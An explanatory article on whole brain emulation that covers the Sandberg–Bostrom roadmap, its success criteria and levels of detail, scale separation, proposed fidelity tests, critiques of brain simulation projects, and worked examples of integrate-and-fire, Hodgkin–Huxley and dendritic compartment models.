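# Whole brain emulation: how much neural detail it needs, and whether anatomy is enough

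## What a brain emulation is and what it has to reproduce

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it works as the original brain did. Popular writing often calls it "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, was the first detailed technical roadmap, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress. Nobody has yet emulated a mammal's brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation with an investigator who co-wrote the 2025 report, estimated that a human emulation was a few decades away.

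The difficulty of emulating a brain depends on how much of its detail the model must include, and on whether anatomy, which microscopes can record from dead tissue, supplies that detail.

### Neurons, synapses and chemical signals

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out along a fibre called the axon. Inside the cell, the signals are electrical. The cell's membrane holds a small voltage, which changes when protein pores called ion channels open and close to let charged atoms through. When the voltage passes a threshold, many channels open at once and a pulse called a spike, lasting about a thousandth of a second, runs down the axon. In recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly from patients, neurons often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second.

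Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and raises (excitation) or lowers (inhibition) the next neuron's voltage. Synaptic strength is the size of this voltage change. Recent use alters it briefly, and learning alters it for longer. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and expected more to be found.

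A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. By itself, it does not include ion channels or neuromodulators, and it gives the number of synapses but not their strength.

The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the head. It rests on a method devised by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who explains in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* that she dissolves the brain into a soup and counts the cell nuclei. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data cannot justify so exact a number and gives a range of 61 to 99 billion. Synapse estimates vary more widely. Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) for the whole brain,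 and a firmer 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex, the layered outer sheet. Because synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand to one or more, this tenfold uncertainty affects the size of a model more than the dispute over neurons.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

The route to emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom consider technologically simplest starts with a scan that destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image every section, usually with an electron microscope.

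The next step is to turn the images into a model. Software lines up the sections, traces each neuron from one section to the next, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types, and people correct its mistakes. The model also needs estimates of properties that the images do not show directly, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each cell fires.

Finally, a computer runs the model, applying local rules to every part at each small time step. The brain model exchanges signals with a simulated or robotic body in an environment. Its motor signals move the body, and the movements change its sensory input. Sandberg and Bostrom think a crude body would be enough at first, but that a human emulation could not go long without a body, because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

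Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how thought arises. The roadmap's working hypothesis is that a complete database of the brain's parts, plus the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, would be enough, much as a mechanic could copy an engine piece by piece without knowing why its designer chose that layout. Some understanding is still needed to decide which properties to record.

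A scan of dead tissue does not capture the activity under way when the brain died. Working memory may exist only as ongoing neural firing, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to wake with amnesia for the period just before the scan. They do not think this loss would destroy the person's identity, because people have recovered with their identities intact from near-drownings in cold water during which brain activity stopped. These recoveries are good evidence that a person can survive an interruption in brain activity, but weaker evidence about scanning, because a chilled brain keeps its molecules and a chemically fixed and sliced brain may not.

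Zanichelli and colleagues propose also recording activity in the living brain before death. Researchers can use some recordings to set the values that anatomy doesn't determine, and others to test the finished model. This is realistic for worms and young zebrafish. In people, surgeons have used a single high-density probe to record about a hundred neurons at once, out of some 86 billion. A human emulation would therefore have to get nearly all its detail from preserved tissue, supplemented by what researchers had learned from other brains.

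### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets one computer run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's processor and memory step by step. It leaves out the currents in the transistors because the programs depend only on the currents' effect on the stored information.

Sandberg and Bostrom make the idea precise in a footnote. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. Then:

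x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

The update rule f advances the state by one step, and the output rule g turns the state into outward behaviour. A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It is a simulation if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if F = f as well. The outputs then agree because the inner steps agree, rather than because G converts the wrong inner states into the right answers. The model's states may take a different form, provided each state of the original matches exactly one state of the model.

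A pocket calculator shows the difference between simulation and emulation. It adds column by column and carries the ones. A printed table of every sum up to 999 simulates the calculator because it gives the same answers over that range, but it only lists answers and has no row for 1,000 + 1. A program that adds column by column and carries the ones emulates the calculator, and it can add 1,000 + 1 because it uses the same method. Zanichelli and colleagues give a language model trained on a person's diary as an example of a mere simulation.

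A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real-time speed. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The rules for how the neurons affected each other were therefore largely guesswork.

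People also use the word "emulation" loosely. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that in 2026 a co-founder of the company Eon Systems announced the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", a fruit fly walking and feeding in a virtual world. The published model on which Eon built follows the fly's real wiring, but it scales the strength of every synapse by a single fitted number and omits neuromodulation beyond plain excitation and inhibition. Whether such a model satisfies F = f depends on what the state x includes. The fly model arguably satisfies it if x holds only spikes and connections, but not if x includes the concentrations of signalling chemicals. The definition doesn't specify what x includes, and Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail one could choose.

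### Why the copy need not repeat the original's future

No copy of a brain could meet the footnote's definition, taken strictly, because it requires the gap between the two states, |x(t) − X(t)|, to stay small. In a chaotic system, even a slight difference at the start grows until the two histories have little in common, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. Every scan has some error, so every emulation would drift from its original.

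But a brain started twice from the same state would diverge from itself too, because synapses release transmitter unreliably and heat jostles the molecules. People nonetheless keep their memories and habits. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a softer standard, under which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then follows a course that the original might have followed. If someone asked to name a fruit says "pear", her emulation could say "plum" and still meet this standard, but it would fail if it answered in a language she never learned.

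Under this standard, a model can leave out detail finer than the noise, so the noise limits how precise its numbers must be. Testers have to compare the range of behaviour over many trials, because even a perfect copy would soon stop matching the original spike by spike. However, small errors in the same direction at every synapse add up, whereas random errors tend to cancel across thousands of synapses. A model whose synapses were all slightly too strong could therefore pass the test at each synapse and still behave wrongly as a whole.

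### What counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of criteria, from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

| Criterion | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A match between the scan and the parts list, object by object |
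| 3 | Functional emulation | Basic brain activity typical of the species, such as waking or slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most memories and skills kept |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the original person |
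| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

Criteria 4 and 5 matter most for the question of detail because their requirements differ. If the scanned brain belonged to a pianist, a species-generic emulation (criterion 4) would have to be able to learn the piano, as most people can, while an individual emulation (criterion 5) would have to play already, with her repertoire and bad habits. Learning depends on the right rules for how cells of each type respond, how synapses change with use, and how circuits reorganise over months. Her repertoire depends on particular values in whatever structures her brain used to store it. A scan that blurred those values could still be good enough for criterion 4. Conversely, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation meant to run faithfully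 for only a few days could leave out the birth of new neurons, a slow process that might matter for long-term learning.

The wording of criterion 5 is also less demanding than it may look. An emulation could be closer to one brain than to any other and still preserve little of it, just as a fingerprint can identify a person while preserving almost nothing about her. The requirement that most memories and skills survive is harder to meet. Researchers could test this in animals by training a snail or an insect, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response.

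Criteria 6b and 6c depend on premises that a scan cannot establish. The philosopher David Chalmers raised both issues at a 2009 conference, asking whether an uploaded system would be conscious and whether it would be him, according to Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010). He saw no difference in principle between neurons and silicon. Sandberg and Bostrom note that criterion 6b assumes multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a narrower premise, that a machine need not duplicate the brain's biology but its own physical dynamics must have the organisation that matters for consciousness. Merely fitting the description of the right computation is not enough on this view. Two people could therefore accept every measurement of an emulation and still disagree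 about whether it is conscious.

The same holds for identity. Chalmers thought gradual replacement, neuron by neuron, was the safest route. But he also suggested that if waking each morning is like the start of a new person, and that is good enough for ordinary survival, then reconstruction after death would be good enough too. Others hold that any copy is immediately a distinct person. The emulation's own testimony would confirm that the copy was accurate, but not that the original person had survived. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, pointed out that a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm.

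### Two senses of "anatomy is enough"

"Anatomy is enough" can mean that the structure of a dead brain reveals how that brain worked. For example, a synapse in an electron microscope image is probably inhibitory if it comes from a smooth neuron of a certain shape, so a modeller can infer something about its function from the image. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it unclear how much a synapse's geometry could reveal about its strength or the type of neuromodulator. Inferring such properties from shape, size and molecules is called structure-to-function inference, which Zanichelli and colleagues still described as an unsolved challenge in 2025.

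The phrase can also mean that knowledge of the typical human brain can replace a scan of one person's. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that engineers might scan one spinal cord, attach the same generic model of it to every emulated brain, and let each brain adapt. This could take months of the emulation's own time, during which the simulated body would be more or less paralysed. They doubt that a generic cord would threaten anyone's identity, since people with spinal injuries remain themselves. Using a generic cortex would go much further. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count a model of a whole organism built from species data as a true emulation, because it copies no individual.

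Either claim could be true without the other. If researchers could tell every synapse's strength from its shape, but people's memories depended on how their synapses differed from other people's, a scan of the person would be enough to emulate them, but an atlas of the species would not. The reverse could be true of the worm *C. elegans*. Its 300 or so neurons connect in much the same pattern in every animal, so researchers could measure signals in many living worms and combine the results into an emulation of a typical worm, even if they couldn't infer the strength of a dead worm's synapses from their shape.

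## Levels of detail and the search for a sufficient one

John Fiala presented a scale of levels of detail at the 2007 workshop in Oxford, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. The scale runs from level 1, the coarsest, to level 11, the finest. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something smaller. A modeller who stops at a given level therefore assumes that the finer additions make no important difference.

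| Level | Name | What the model tracks | What it assumes it can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and how the mind processes it, as in classic AI | The brain's anatomy |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, joined by the wiring typical of the species | The neurons inside each area |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time | The timing of single spikes |
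| 4 | Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and firing properties, and the changing state of its synapses | Ion channels and the currents they carry |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and the effects of modulation | The cell's chemistry beyond its ions |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism | Protein levels and gene activity |
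| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression | How proteins join into complexes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The way protein units fit together | Where in the cell the complexes sit |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | The location of complexes and the cell's inner geometry | The movements of single molecules |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule | Quantum effects |
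| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Nothing on the ladder |

Level 4 models usually consist of point neurons, which have no shape and fire when their summed inputs reach a threshold. Level 5 models are usually compartment models, which divide each neuron into connected segments with their own voltages and ion channels. The fruit-fly model behind Eon's demonstration is roughly at level 4.

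An emulation can use different levels of detail for different parts. A computer emulator can run ordinary arithmetic directly on the host machine's processor, but may need to simulate the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that the first brain emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because engineers will not yet know what they can safely leave out.

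### What coarse and fine models need

A finer model requires less understanding of the brain but more data and computing. To model a brain area at level 1, a programmer would have to know what the area computes and write software that computes it. At level 10, she would need to know little beyond the mechanics of molecules, which physicists understand well, but she would also need the position of every molecule. Level 5 requires the biophysics of the cell membrane, which is harder to understand than mechanics but, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, easier than the functions of whole brain areas.

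The kind of data needed also changes with the level of detail. A fine model needs an enormous number of simple facts, such as the positions and types of molecules. A coarse model needs far fewer, but they describe the content of someone's mental processes, which no microscope shows directly. Computing demands rise steeply as models become finer. Level 11 may be impossible, and the main obstacle may be the limits quantum physics places on scanning rather than computing power.

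This trade explains why modellers prefer the middle of the ladder. It gives no evidence that the middle is detailed enough.

### Scale separation

A level of detail is sufficient if the brain has scale separation there, meaning that a modeller can predict large-scale behaviour without tracking smaller-scale detail. Sandberg and Bostrom say this can happen when the scales of different aspects of a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time.

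In a laser, vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but physicists can accurately simulate how the patterns of light, called modes, grow and decay without following any individual atom. A computer's logic is similarly separate from the electric currents in its circuits, so an emulator needs to copy only the bits. Turbulent fluid lacks this separation, so nobody can predict its large-scale flow exactly without also simulating the small-scale flow.

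The condition can be written as a probability. Let c(t) be the coarse state at time t, such as the strengths of all the synapses, and let d(t) be the detail beneath it, such as the arrangement of receptor molecules at each synapse. The scales are separate if, within some tolerance:

P(c(t+1) | c(t), d(t)) = P(c(t+1) | c(t))

When this condition holds, anyone who knows the coarse state c gains nothing from the detail when predicting the next coarse state. Suppose two synapses have the same strength but different arrangements of receptors. If they respond identically to the next spike but change by different amounts after an hour of practice, the condition holds for signalling but not for learning. A modeller could fix this by adding a variable to c, such as each synapse's readiness to change. There is a limit to this approach, because a cell model with enough added variables becomes a molecular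 model.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have a cut-off. A simple rule for how a synapse affects signals and changes strength might replace its detailed chemistry. A model might also track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that minicolumns, small groups of neurons in the cortex, could replace single neurons. Modelling the brain as a system of atoms would probably work, but it would take an enormous amount of computing power. They accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no usable cut-off.

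### The argument for a sufficient level

The roadmap's assumptions amount to an argument with three premises:

1. A computer can in principle compute brain activity, or else the parts it cannot compute have no effect on behaviour.
2. At some scale between atoms and the whole brain, the brain's large-scale behaviour does not depend on the detail below, except through its effects at that scale.
3. Researchers can understand the parts at that scale well enough to model them, and can build a computer able to run the model.

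It follows that a model which copies every part at that scale, with the right values, will do what the brain does.

The first premise rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute every function that is physically computable. The thesis is unproven. One worry is that voltages in a brain vary smoothly, whereas a digital computer stores a limited number of digits and advances in steps. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe one resulting error, in which model neurons fire in artificial synchrony if the time step is too long. The synchrony gradually disappears as the step gets shorter, so modellers can control this error by using shorter steps, which take more computation. Even if quantum effects matter to the mind, Sandberg and Bostrom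 think a quantum simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly suffice. The first premise therefore looks fairly safe, but it is weak, because a process can be computable and still need a computer that nobody could build.

The second premise is the most doubtful. In 2008, Houweling and Brecht reported that stimulating a single neuron can influence a decision about a sensation. If a single cell can change what an animal does, small errors in a model might also change its behavior.

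However, a level 4 model already tracks the spikes of every neuron, so the experiment counts mainly against levels 1 to 3, which track areas or averages. To extend the objection to level 4, a critic would need to show that something smaller than a spike can affect behaviour. For example, a few ion channels might determine whether a neuron close to its threshold fires.

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. If ion channels open partly at random, an emulation has to match only the odds of their opening, which a random number generator can do without tracking the molecules. But the standard does not establish that there is a level below which all detail can be ignored, and it does not justify leaving out a mechanism that acts in one direction, such as a chemical that makes millions of neurons at once easier to excite.

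Genetics gives another reason to consider detail below the level of the neuron. Linssen and Koene cite studies of more than 200,000 people which found hundreds of places in the genome associated with scores on intelligence tests, each with a tiny effect. One gene, COMT, codes for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and a common variant of it is associated with better working memory. Molecular differences evidently affect thinking, but a model might not need to include the COMT protein itself if it had the right dopamine level, which is a coarser detail.

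Memory is a harder case because, according to evidence Linssen and Koene cite, stabilising a memory depends on making new proteins. A model without proteins might behave correctly for a few hours and then fail to keep what it had learned. So the level of detail needed may depend on how long the emulation has to run and what it has to do. A level that produced normal sleep and waking (criterion 3) could be too coarse for a lifetime of learning.

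The third premise is strongest for electrical activity. Linssen and Koene say that compartment models predict very well when a neuron fires. They also list many factors that affect how neurons compute and how synapses change, including signalling molecules inside the cell, gene regulation and non-neuronal cells called glia. If the sufficient scale included all of these, researchers would have to model parts they understand much less well.

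### Expert opinion in 2007 and 2025

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus appeared to be that emulation would require a resolution of levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics.

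Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain probably required at least level 4, while other participants thought it required at least level 5. Fiala expected that an emulation would need level 6 or finer to include everything that ion channels, internal signalling molecules, adapting proteins and unreliable synapses contribute to the brain's computing.

The poll shows what a small group of interested specialists believed. The roadmap names thirteen participants, from fields including nanotechnology and computing as well as neuroscience. It doesn't describe an experiment that would have settled the disagreement over levels 4 and 5.

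In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that experts disagree about whether an emulation can stop at the level of neurons or must include individual molecules and their shapes. They also listed features whose importance researchers understand poorly, including glia, neuromodulators, particular proteins and gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells).

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a table with seven dimensions instead of one ladder, so a model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another. It also defines a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have to count as an emulation. The accompanying website lists five requirements, which appear in the last column here.

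| Dimension | Least detailed | Steps in between | Most detailed | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Simple, then complex statistical rules | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | One or more brain areas, then about the whole brain | About the whole body | About all the brain's neurons |
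| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory, then some subclasses | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | A diversity of types |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes, then more extensive ones | Full, with connections growing and disappearing | Not listed |
| Neuron model | None specified | Units without spikes, then point neurons | Compartment models | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator, then several | Interacting systems with feedback | Not listed |
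| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | Hundreds of milliseconds or more, then the timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

The report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, while the website's definition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

The minimum requirements omit plasticity and neuromodulation, so a model could qualify as a minimal emulation without being able to learn. It would fail the roadmap's criterion for a species-generic emulation, which includes a full capacity for learning. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a model that meets the minimum only a candidate, whose faithfulness can be measured separately. They also rate a model's outputs separately, by the complexity of its behaviour, the personality traits it shows, how well it copes with unfamiliar situations, and how long it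 can keep learning.

A month later, Schons, the physician who led the project, gave a stricter definition in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He defines a "biologically faithful" emulation as one with compartment models, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. He calls it "absolutely unclear" how much accuracy an emulation would need to preserve someone's identity. The two definitions differ on the features whose importance is disputed, so whether a model counts as an emulation can depend on which definition its makers adopt.

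### How to test whether a level is enough

The direct test of a level of detail is to build a coarse model and a fine model of the same circuit and give them the same inputs. According to Linssen and Koene, a model of the primary visual cortex published in 2020 had a fully detailed version and a simplified one, which were compared using tests of visual acuity. Schons puts the model at about 52,000 mouse neurons, with connection properties inferred from several datasets and then adjusted until the firing matched recordings from living animals.

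If a detailed model and its simplified version agree, the simplification has lost little. Both could still be wrong about the mouse, since a mechanism missing from the detailed model is also missing from the simplified one. A crude model with enough adjustable numbers can also match the recordings used to tune it, so the comparison has to include inputs that were not used in the tuning. Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to disturb the real circuit, for example by silencing chosen neurons, and check whether the model responds the same way.

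The search for a sufficient level of detail may not reveal a sharp cut-off. Detailed neuron models can have thousands of compartments. The error rises gradually as modellers merge them, and no established rule says how many are adequate. Modellers have to choose how much error to accept based on what the model is for.

Linssen and Koene accept this and propose to choose the level of detail by testing. They work at the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to mind uploading, and assume from the outset that emulation is feasible. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the original person's, and propose measuring it with two sets of tests.

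Some of the tests compare network activity by measuring how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly different neurons' spikes correlate, whether particular patterns recur, and how the network responds to a stimulus. More than one measure is needed because two networks can have the same average firing rate while their neurons fire in quite different patterns.

Other tests compare cognition and behaviour. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown a fixed number of steps earlier. In the Stroop test, the person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Linssen and Koene would add language tests, mazes, tests of the person's professional skills and questions about private memories. The emulation should match the original person's scores, so if that person has dyslexia, the emulation should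 too.

To decide how much detail an emulation needs, a team could run versions of it with different time steps, numerical precision or biological mechanisms and see which changes affected the test scores. If adding a mechanism changed nothing on any test, engineers would have some reason to omit it, though that inference would depend on the quality of the tests. Linssen and Koene say that a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient, and that no agreed battery or pass mark exists. They suggest testing soon after the procedure because being uploaded might itself change someone's personality and goals.

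None of this is possible in people yet. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) recommends starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, to learn which structures are essential and which are "nice-to-have" before attempting a mammal. Researchers could record a fly or a young zebrafish, disturb its neurons, scan the same animal, and then remove features from a model of it one at a time. Schons warns that generalising from millimetre-sized animals to larger brains is speculative, so a feature unnecessary in a fly might still be necessary in a person.

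Carboncopies runs a Brain Emulation Challenge, in which researchers try to reconstruct synthetic brains from simulated data. The organisers know every connection in a synthetic brain, so they can show exactly where a reconstruction went wrong, which is useful for checking scanning and tracing methods. But the challenge cannot show how much detail emulating a real brain requires, because the organisers decide in advance how much detail a synthetic brain has.

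### Doubts about the whole approach

Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, argue that attempts to simulate complete mammalian brains had not come close to explaining even animal behaviour. They give four reasons: the projects usually lacked a clear hypothesis, had too little data to fix their models' parameters, had to combine levels of organisation that call for different methods and perspectives, and neglected how evolution fits each animal's brain to a particular way of life.

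Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues argued the opposite in *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations* (2019), though not as a reply. They argue that large simulations will probably be indispensable for connecting what neurons do to what brain systems do. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *The scientific case for brain simulations*, they want several simulators at different levels of biological detail, so that researchers can refine competing models against experiments. Researchers could then use a simulation to test whether a certain level of detail explains certain measurements.

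The complaint about missing hypotheses was justified for some projects. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung wrote that the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to simulate a rodent brain, had no well-defined criterion for success. Sandberg and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by listing their assumptions so that experiments could contradict them.

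The shortage of parameters is the most serious of the four problems. Stiefel and Brooks use two small systems as evidence: the worm *C. elegans* and the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Biologists have studied both thoroughly and still do not fully understand them, mainly because the parameters vary and change with experience. Sandberg and Bostrom had named the lobster's ganglion as one of the few networks whose models approached the complexity of the real network. If the ganglion is still not fully understood, a human brain will be far harder to understand.

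OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, offers one answer. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes building many working models and studying the whole range of solutions rather than looking for a single correct one. That could be enough to emulate a typical member of a species. It helps less with emulating a particular individual, because several sets of parameters might all produce normal behaviour while only one matched that individual's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues largely agree with the critics on this point. They describe current models as severely short of data, and say that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters.

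The objection about levels of organisation depends on scale separation. A note in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?* distinguishes abstraction, which removes detail, from idealisation, which distorts the facts. If the scales are separate, a modeller can abstract from the molecules, and high-level activity such as rhythmic firing across a brain area will emerge from accurate parts without being programmed. If they are not, leaving out the molecules also distorts the neurons' behaviour.

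The last objection is that a simulated brain with no body has none of the tasks that evolution fitted it for. This is easier to answer, because emulation plans already include a body and an environment. However, Zanichelli and colleagues found that modellers did not yet routinely include them.

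## How far neurons, synapses and chemical signals can be simplified

If a part of the brain affects behaviour, an emulation has to account for it, but not necessarily in full detail. Temperature affects every neuron, yet a model can represent it with one number instead of tracking how each molecule moves. A dendrite, a synapse or a dose of dopamine might be simplified in a similar way. A modeller has to find out what goes wrong when the model leaves each one out, and whether a few averaged variables would fix the error.

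### Neurons without a shape

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a type of point neuron, reduces a cell to a single voltage, V. Input current raises the voltage, which otherwise leaks back towards a resting value E:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × I

Here, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage V responds. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

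Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts (mV) and fires at −50 mV, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 100 megohms. A steady current of 0.25 nanoamps would eventually raise its voltage by R × I = 25 mV if it didn't fire first. Starting from rest, the voltage after t milliseconds is:

V(t) = −70 + 25(1 − e^(−t/20))

The neuron's voltage reaches the threshold after 20 × ln 5, or about 32 milliseconds. If each spike resets the voltage to −70 mV, the neuron fires about 31 times a second. A current of 0.19 nanoamps would raise the voltage by only 19 mV, so the neuron would never fire.

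Real neurons respond to a steady current in more varied ways than the basic integrate-and-fire model does. Some fire in bursts, and others start fast and slow down. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who counted how many such features different models can show. The basic integrate-and-fire model shows 3 and takes 5 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes ion channels, shows 19 and takes 1,200 operations. Izhikevich's own model, which has only two changing variables, shows 21 and takes 13.

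A model can therefore reproduce most of the variety in firing without including the channels that cause it. However, the variables in Izhikevich's model do not correspond to particular channels, so a scan that counted a cell's channels would not directly supply their values. His comparison also covers only the cell body, not the dendrites or synapses.

### Ion channels

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard model of the spike in 1952. They treated the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, and each type of channel as an adjustable resistor:

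C dV/dt = I − I_Na − I_K − I_leak

I_Na = g_Na × m³h × (V − E_Na)

C is the membrane's capacitance, and the three currents subtracted from the input are sodium, potassium and a constant leak. In the sodium current, g_Na is the conductance when every sodium channel is open, and E_Na is the voltage at which the net flow of sodium stops. The variables m and h run from 0 to 1 and describe gates in the channels. Each gate moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage:

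dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τ_m(V)

When an input raises the voltage, m grows quickly. Because the model cubes m, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the sodium conductance by 729 if h stays the same. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates. Then h, which changes more slowly, falls, and the sodium channels shut. Meanwhile, potassium channels open and let charge out, so the voltage falls. The integrate-and-fire model replaces this sequence with a threshold and a reset.

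The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the average behaviour of many ion channels. Each channel is either open or shut, and the term m³h gives the fraction of a large population of sodium channels that is open. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote their equations before anyone had identified a channel protein, and their success is good evidence that a model of electrical signalling does not usually need to track each molecule. Averaging assumes that channels act independently, that their gates respond only to voltage or something similarly simple, such as the calcium level, and that the voltage is the same across the patch of membrane.

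Researchers don't know how the gates of every ion channel behave. In *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small artificial neural network could learn the unknown behaviour. They replaced the potassium channel in a simulated Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with a network and trained it on a single voltage recording. In successful runs, the network recovered the missing gate's behaviour and predicted responses to currents well above and below the one used in training. It was less accurate at very high and low voltages, which the neuron seldom reached. The method could recover averaged properties only from cells whose voltage researchers can record, which excludes dead cells.

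### Where an input lands on a dendrite

A dendritic tree does not share one voltage. Along a fibre with no active channels, a steady voltage fades with distance x in proportion to e^(−x/λ). The length constant λ is typically 2 to 5 millimetres, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Compartment models handle this by letting current flow between neighbouring segments in proportion to the difference in their voltages:

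C_n dV_n/dt = I_n + Σ g_nm (V_m − V_n)

I_n is the current through the membrane of segment n, from its synapses and channels. The sum adds the current from each neighbouring segment m, and g_nm is the conductance between n and m. Modellers commonly make each segment a tenth to a twentieth of λ long. At a twentieth of λ, the voltage differs by about 5% from one segment to the next. Heavily branching neurons need segments of about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) or less, because their forks are close together.

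A hypothetical neuron with two branches, A and B, shows why the position of an input can matter. Each input raises the voltage of its branch by 5 mV. If a branch's voltage rises by 15 mV or more, extra channels open and add another 20 mV. Half of each branch's rise reaches the cell body, and the neuron fires if the voltage there rises by 15 mV.

If four inputs arrive at once on branch A, they raise its voltage by 20 mV, and the extra channels increase that rise to 40 mV. The cell body rises by 20 mV and the neuron fires. If two inputs arrive on each branch instead, both branches rise by 10 mV and the extra channels stay shut. The cell body rises by 5 + 5 = 10 mV and the neuron doesn't fire. A point neuron that only added its inputs would respond the same way in both cases.

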